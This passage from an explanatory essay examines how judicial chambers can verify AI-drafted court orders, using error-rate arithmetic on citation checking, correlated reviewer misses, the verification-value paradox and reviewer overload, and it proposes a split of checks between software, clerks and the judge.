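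Asking the models to be stricter also produces more false alarms. Verma told them to confirm that quoted words were on the page and to ignore similarity of topic. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning then caught 73% of the wrong pages in opinions instead of 60%, but the share of sound citations it flagged rose from 13% to 20%. In an order with 30 citations, that is about six false alarms. If each takes five minutes to clear, the clerk spends half an hour on them and still can't rely on the citations the model didn't flag.

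### Thirty citations, one reader or two

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an order has 30 citations and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so about 45% of such orders contain at least one error. A reader who catches 80% of errors cuts the rate per citation to 0.4%, which leaves at least one error in about 11% of orders. A second reader who independently catches 80% of the remaining errors brings this down to about 2%.

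At the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, 31% of unchecked orders would contain a nonexistent or misnamed case, compared with 87% at the GPT-5.1 rate.

The results from Das and colleagues allow a rough test of the assumption that errors occur independently. For their best system, the same formula predicts a bad claim in about 24% of the data protection answers and 9% of the civil law answers, close to the actual 20% and 8%. For one of the weakest systems, it predicts a bad claim in 70% of the civil law answers, but the actual share was 46% because the errors were bunched in fewer answers. When errors bunch, a clerk who finds one has good reason to recheck the whole draft, which Wingate's chambers apparently did not do.

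The assumption that the two readers are independent is much less safe. Suppose that 80% of errors are easy and each reader catches 95% of them, while 20% are hard and each reader catches only a fifth of them. A hard error might be a citation to a real case on the right topic whose holding differs slightly from the draft's confident description of it. Each reader still catches 80% of errors overall. But the first reader has already removed most of the easy errors, and the second is likely to miss the hard ones too. Together they miss 13% of errors, instead of the 4% they would miss if they were independent, and an error remains in about 7.5% of orders instead of 2%. A third reader of the same kind would only reduce that 7.5% to 6%.

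The two readers in this example never speak to each other, but they miss the same errors because the same plausible wording misleads them both. If the second reader also knows that a colleague has approved the draft, the two will probably miss more of the same errors.

Software checkers also make overlapping errors. Demir tested accepting the best generative model's answer only when a second type of model, which outputs probabilities instead of text, agreed. This halved the number of wrong citations. The drop should have been much larger if the two models' errors were unrelated, because a wrong answer would get through only when both picked the same wrong description for the same question.

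Changing what the second person looks at should help more than adding readers. Someone in chambers could list each citation with the page, any quotation and the claim it is cited for, then give the second checker the list and the sources but not the draft. Without the surrounding argument, the checker would have to open each case to see whether it supports the claim. If this made the hard errors as easy to catch as the others, only about 0.6% of orders would still contain an error.

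At five minutes a citation, one reading takes two and a half hours and two take five. If the model saved a clerk six hours of drafting, chambers still save time with two readers. If it saved three hours, chambers gain half an hour with one reader and lose two hours with two. The five-minute figure is also an assumption. It may be more than a familiar precedent needs, but it is far too short for a long opinion the checker has never read.

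Chambers should check a human draft too, so not all of this time is extra work caused by AI. But a clerk who writes an order without AI has normally read the cases along the way. With an AI draft, no clerk has done that reading yet, and the first two and a half hours mostly make up for it.

### The verification-value paradox

Some critics think checking will usually consume the time saved. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that each gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers (the time saved minus the work of verification) is often negligible. On this view, a faster model doesn't help much, because the bottleneck is the time, skill and ethical attention that checking takes, as eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) explains.

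*Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) bases the need for verification on a lawyer's duty of honesty to the court. A lawyer must vouch for every statement in a filing, but a model cannot tell whether its statements are true and doesn't show how it reached them, so the lawyer has to verify everything. Yuvaraj adds that mistakes do more harm as people trust AI more, which makes checking more important. The argument applies at least as well to judges, whose errors bind people who did not choose the judge.

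He presents the paradox as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that his article contains no new data and that lawyers use AI for parts of a file, not for everything at once. The second objection is a good one. In the worked example, the time spent checking depends on the number of citations, while the time saved depends on how much prose the model writes. A long procedural history with two citations may save an hour of drafting and take twenty minutes to compare with the docket. A dense legal analysis with 30 citations could easily take more time to check than it saves.

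The paradox also depends on software being unable to make checking much easier. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports Yuvaraj's argument that automated checking may suffer from the same detachment from reality and lack of transparency. That is true of the models in Verma's test, but not of looking up a reference in a complete database or searching a page for a quotation, since neither relies on a model's output.

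A judge can also reduce the checking time by asking for fewer citations. An order with ten citations takes 50 minutes to check, compared with two and a half hours for one with 30. If each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of drafts with ten citations contain an error, compared with 45% of drafts with 30. Many of the 20 omitted citations may only repeat a settled rule.

### Scaling checks to tested reliability

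Chambers could check a tool's work less closely on tasks where it has proved reliable. Williams finds this idea in the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on AI, which accepts less checking when earlier tests give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". But these tests mostly don't exist. Chambers would need to know how often a tool fails at a task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a person is to catch them. Williams argues that courts rely instead on policies, training and review duties, none of which helps a clerk work out where to look.

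For more than a decade, courts have accepted software that picks out the relevant documents from a large collection of evidence, because people can review a sample and estimate how much the software missed. Williams doubts that sampling would work for generated documents, since each one is unique and reviewing it may take as much work as rewriting it. Citations are the most likely exception, because they can be counted and a reviewer can establish whether each cited case exists.

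Even for citations, a convincing test has to be large. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below 2%, a court would have to check about 150 citations, or five orders like the one in the example, and find no errors. But at a 2% error rate, 45% of such orders would contain an error. To be equally confident that fewer than one unchecked order in 20 contains an error, the court would have to check about 1,750 citations, or 58 orders, and find no errors. A single judge is unlikely to do this before the supplier changes the model, but a court administration could pool results from many chambers and repeat the test after each update.

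Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification too costly:

- decline the task
- do it without the tool
- use the tool only for parts that are tested and easy to check
- verify everything anyway
- verify what is feasible and accept the remaining risk

A judge can't decline to decide a case, and accepting the remaining risk is harder to justify for a judge than for a lawyer because it falls on the parties. That leaves the middle three options, and for most chambers the sensible choice is to use the tool for limited parts of the order.

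### When careful reading stops being careful

All of these calculations assume that a reader keeps catching 80% of errors. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that this kind of assumption fails when there is too much to read. Reviewers can do their job only if the total time the documents need fits within the hours they have. Otherwise they skip or skim documents, though the institution may still record each one as reviewed. The reviewer can then become what the researcher Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed without having had real control.

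Expertise does not prevent inadequate checking. Naito cites evidence that when US patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones. Expert reviewers also passed papers for two leading computer science conferences in 2025 without stopping fabricated references. About one in 20 of the accepted papers contained at least two references that were probably fabricated.

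More accurate drafts may not solve the problem, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate per citation from 2% to 0.5%, but readers relax and catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. The share of signed orders containing an error would then fall only from 11% to about 8.6%.

If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much enters review. An institution would estimate the burden of each submission from features anyone can count, such as its length and the number of exhibits and legal provisions it cites. It would also cap the hours its reviewers spend each week, and plant known errors from time to time to see whether reviewers still catch them.

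Naito's proposal is theoretical, and he has not tested its scoring system against real review times. It is also designed for places where anyone can submit documents. Litigants can flood a court with AI-written filings, but a court can't easily delay someone's urgent hearing because their papers are long. For submissions over the limit, Naito gives the example of requiring hours of waiting at an office that checks identity. This would be especially unsuitable for a court, though he offers it only to show that a mechanism meeting his requirements is possible.

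The cap makes more sense inside chambers, where the judge controls how many AI drafts the staff produce. A clerk with ten hours a week for checking can cover four orders with 30 citations each. The judge should delay a fifth order or do it without an AI draft. Chambers could also test clerks by planting errors in practice copies, which they must keep away from the docket. A handful of planted errors would give only a rough estimate of how many a clerk catches. A clerk who finds 16 out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

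Naito's objection is weakest for claims that a program can verify mechanically, and he excludes those from his argument. It applies fully to whether a case supports a point, whether the facts are right and whether the reasons are sound. This distinction is a good basis for dividing the work between programs and people.

### Who should check what

A program should extract every citation, look it up to confirm that the source exists, and compare each quotation with the source word for word. It should sort the results into confirmed, not found and not checked, and a clerk should resolve the last two groups by hand. This is easier in Canada, which has a free database covering nearly all rulings since 2001, than in the United States. Free collections there have gaps and often lack the official page numbers, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a query, according to Liu and colleagues.

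The clerk then has to read the cases. A real, accurately quoted citation can still be useless because the ruling comes from another jurisdiction, predates a change in the law or arose at a different stage of a case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes this argument about evaluating models, but a clerk can check for the same problems. Of the 2,203 court matters in the public tracker of AI errors that Demir cites, 933 involved a real authority used for something it did not support, an error that a clerk would miss by only confirming that the cases exist.

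A clerk with the case file should check the draft for factual errors and omissions. Before opening the draft, the clerk should list the parties, the relief each side wants, its main arguments and its most important evidence, so that the draft can't influence the list. The clerk then compares the two, adds a page reference from the file to every factual statement in the draft and deletes any statement that has no source. In the Mississippi case, this would have removed the eleven extra plaintiffs and the four witnesses who were missing from the case file. Ideally, a different clerk wrote the prompts, since someone who has spent hours refining a draft is less likely to notice what it lacks.

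Software can help with this too, but only by suggesting what the clerk should check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries of testimony will contain errors and focuses on directing a human reader to possible omissions and unsupported claims. A clerk who looks only at the flagged passages would miss whatever the software missed. The two and a half hours in the example don't include this work. In a case that depends on its facts, it may take longer than checking the citations.

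The judge is responsible for checking the outcome and reasons. New York's court advisory committee on AI says a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. The judge should therefore settle the outcome before reading the draft and write a few lines, like the memorandum in *Anderson*, recording who wins each issue, which evidence was decisive and which authority controls. She should then read the whole draft against that note. If reading the draft changes her mind, she should go back to the parties' papers before adopting its argument.

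The clerks can also check the draft against the judge's note. If the draft omits a controlling case named in the note or relies on a witness she did not believe, a clerk can spot the mismatch without guessing what she thinks.

### What an overloaded court can drop

A court that doesn't have time for all this should first drop the citations it doesn't need. It can also limit the second reading to the few citations that decide the case. If six of the 30 are decisive, spending ten minutes on each takes an hour. If software has confirmed the other 24 and a clerk spends one minute on each, the total is 84 minutes instead of 150. Some background citations will still be slightly wrong, with a page number that is off or a case that supports a rule less clearly than the order suggests, but these errors would rarely change who wins.

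Courts can also save time by checking some text once and reusing it. A court that hears hundreds of similar debt or eviction cases can have a lawyer verify standard paragraphs on the governing law, record the date, and recheck them when the law changes. Staff then paste in the approved text instead of asking a model to write new paragraphs each time. This gives up some flexibility, but it avoids the risk of a new error whenever a model restates a settled rule.

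Some checks are too important to drop:

- looking up every citation, since software can do most of this in minutes
- opening the authorities that decide the case
- comparing names, facts, quotations from witnesses and the text of the governing law with the originals
- having the judge decide the case and read the order before signing it

Parties without lawyers depend on these checks most. Chambers that don't have time for them should not use an AI draft for that order. Where the law allows a short order, a judge would do better to write half a page citing three authorities she has read than to sign fifteen pages nobody has checked.
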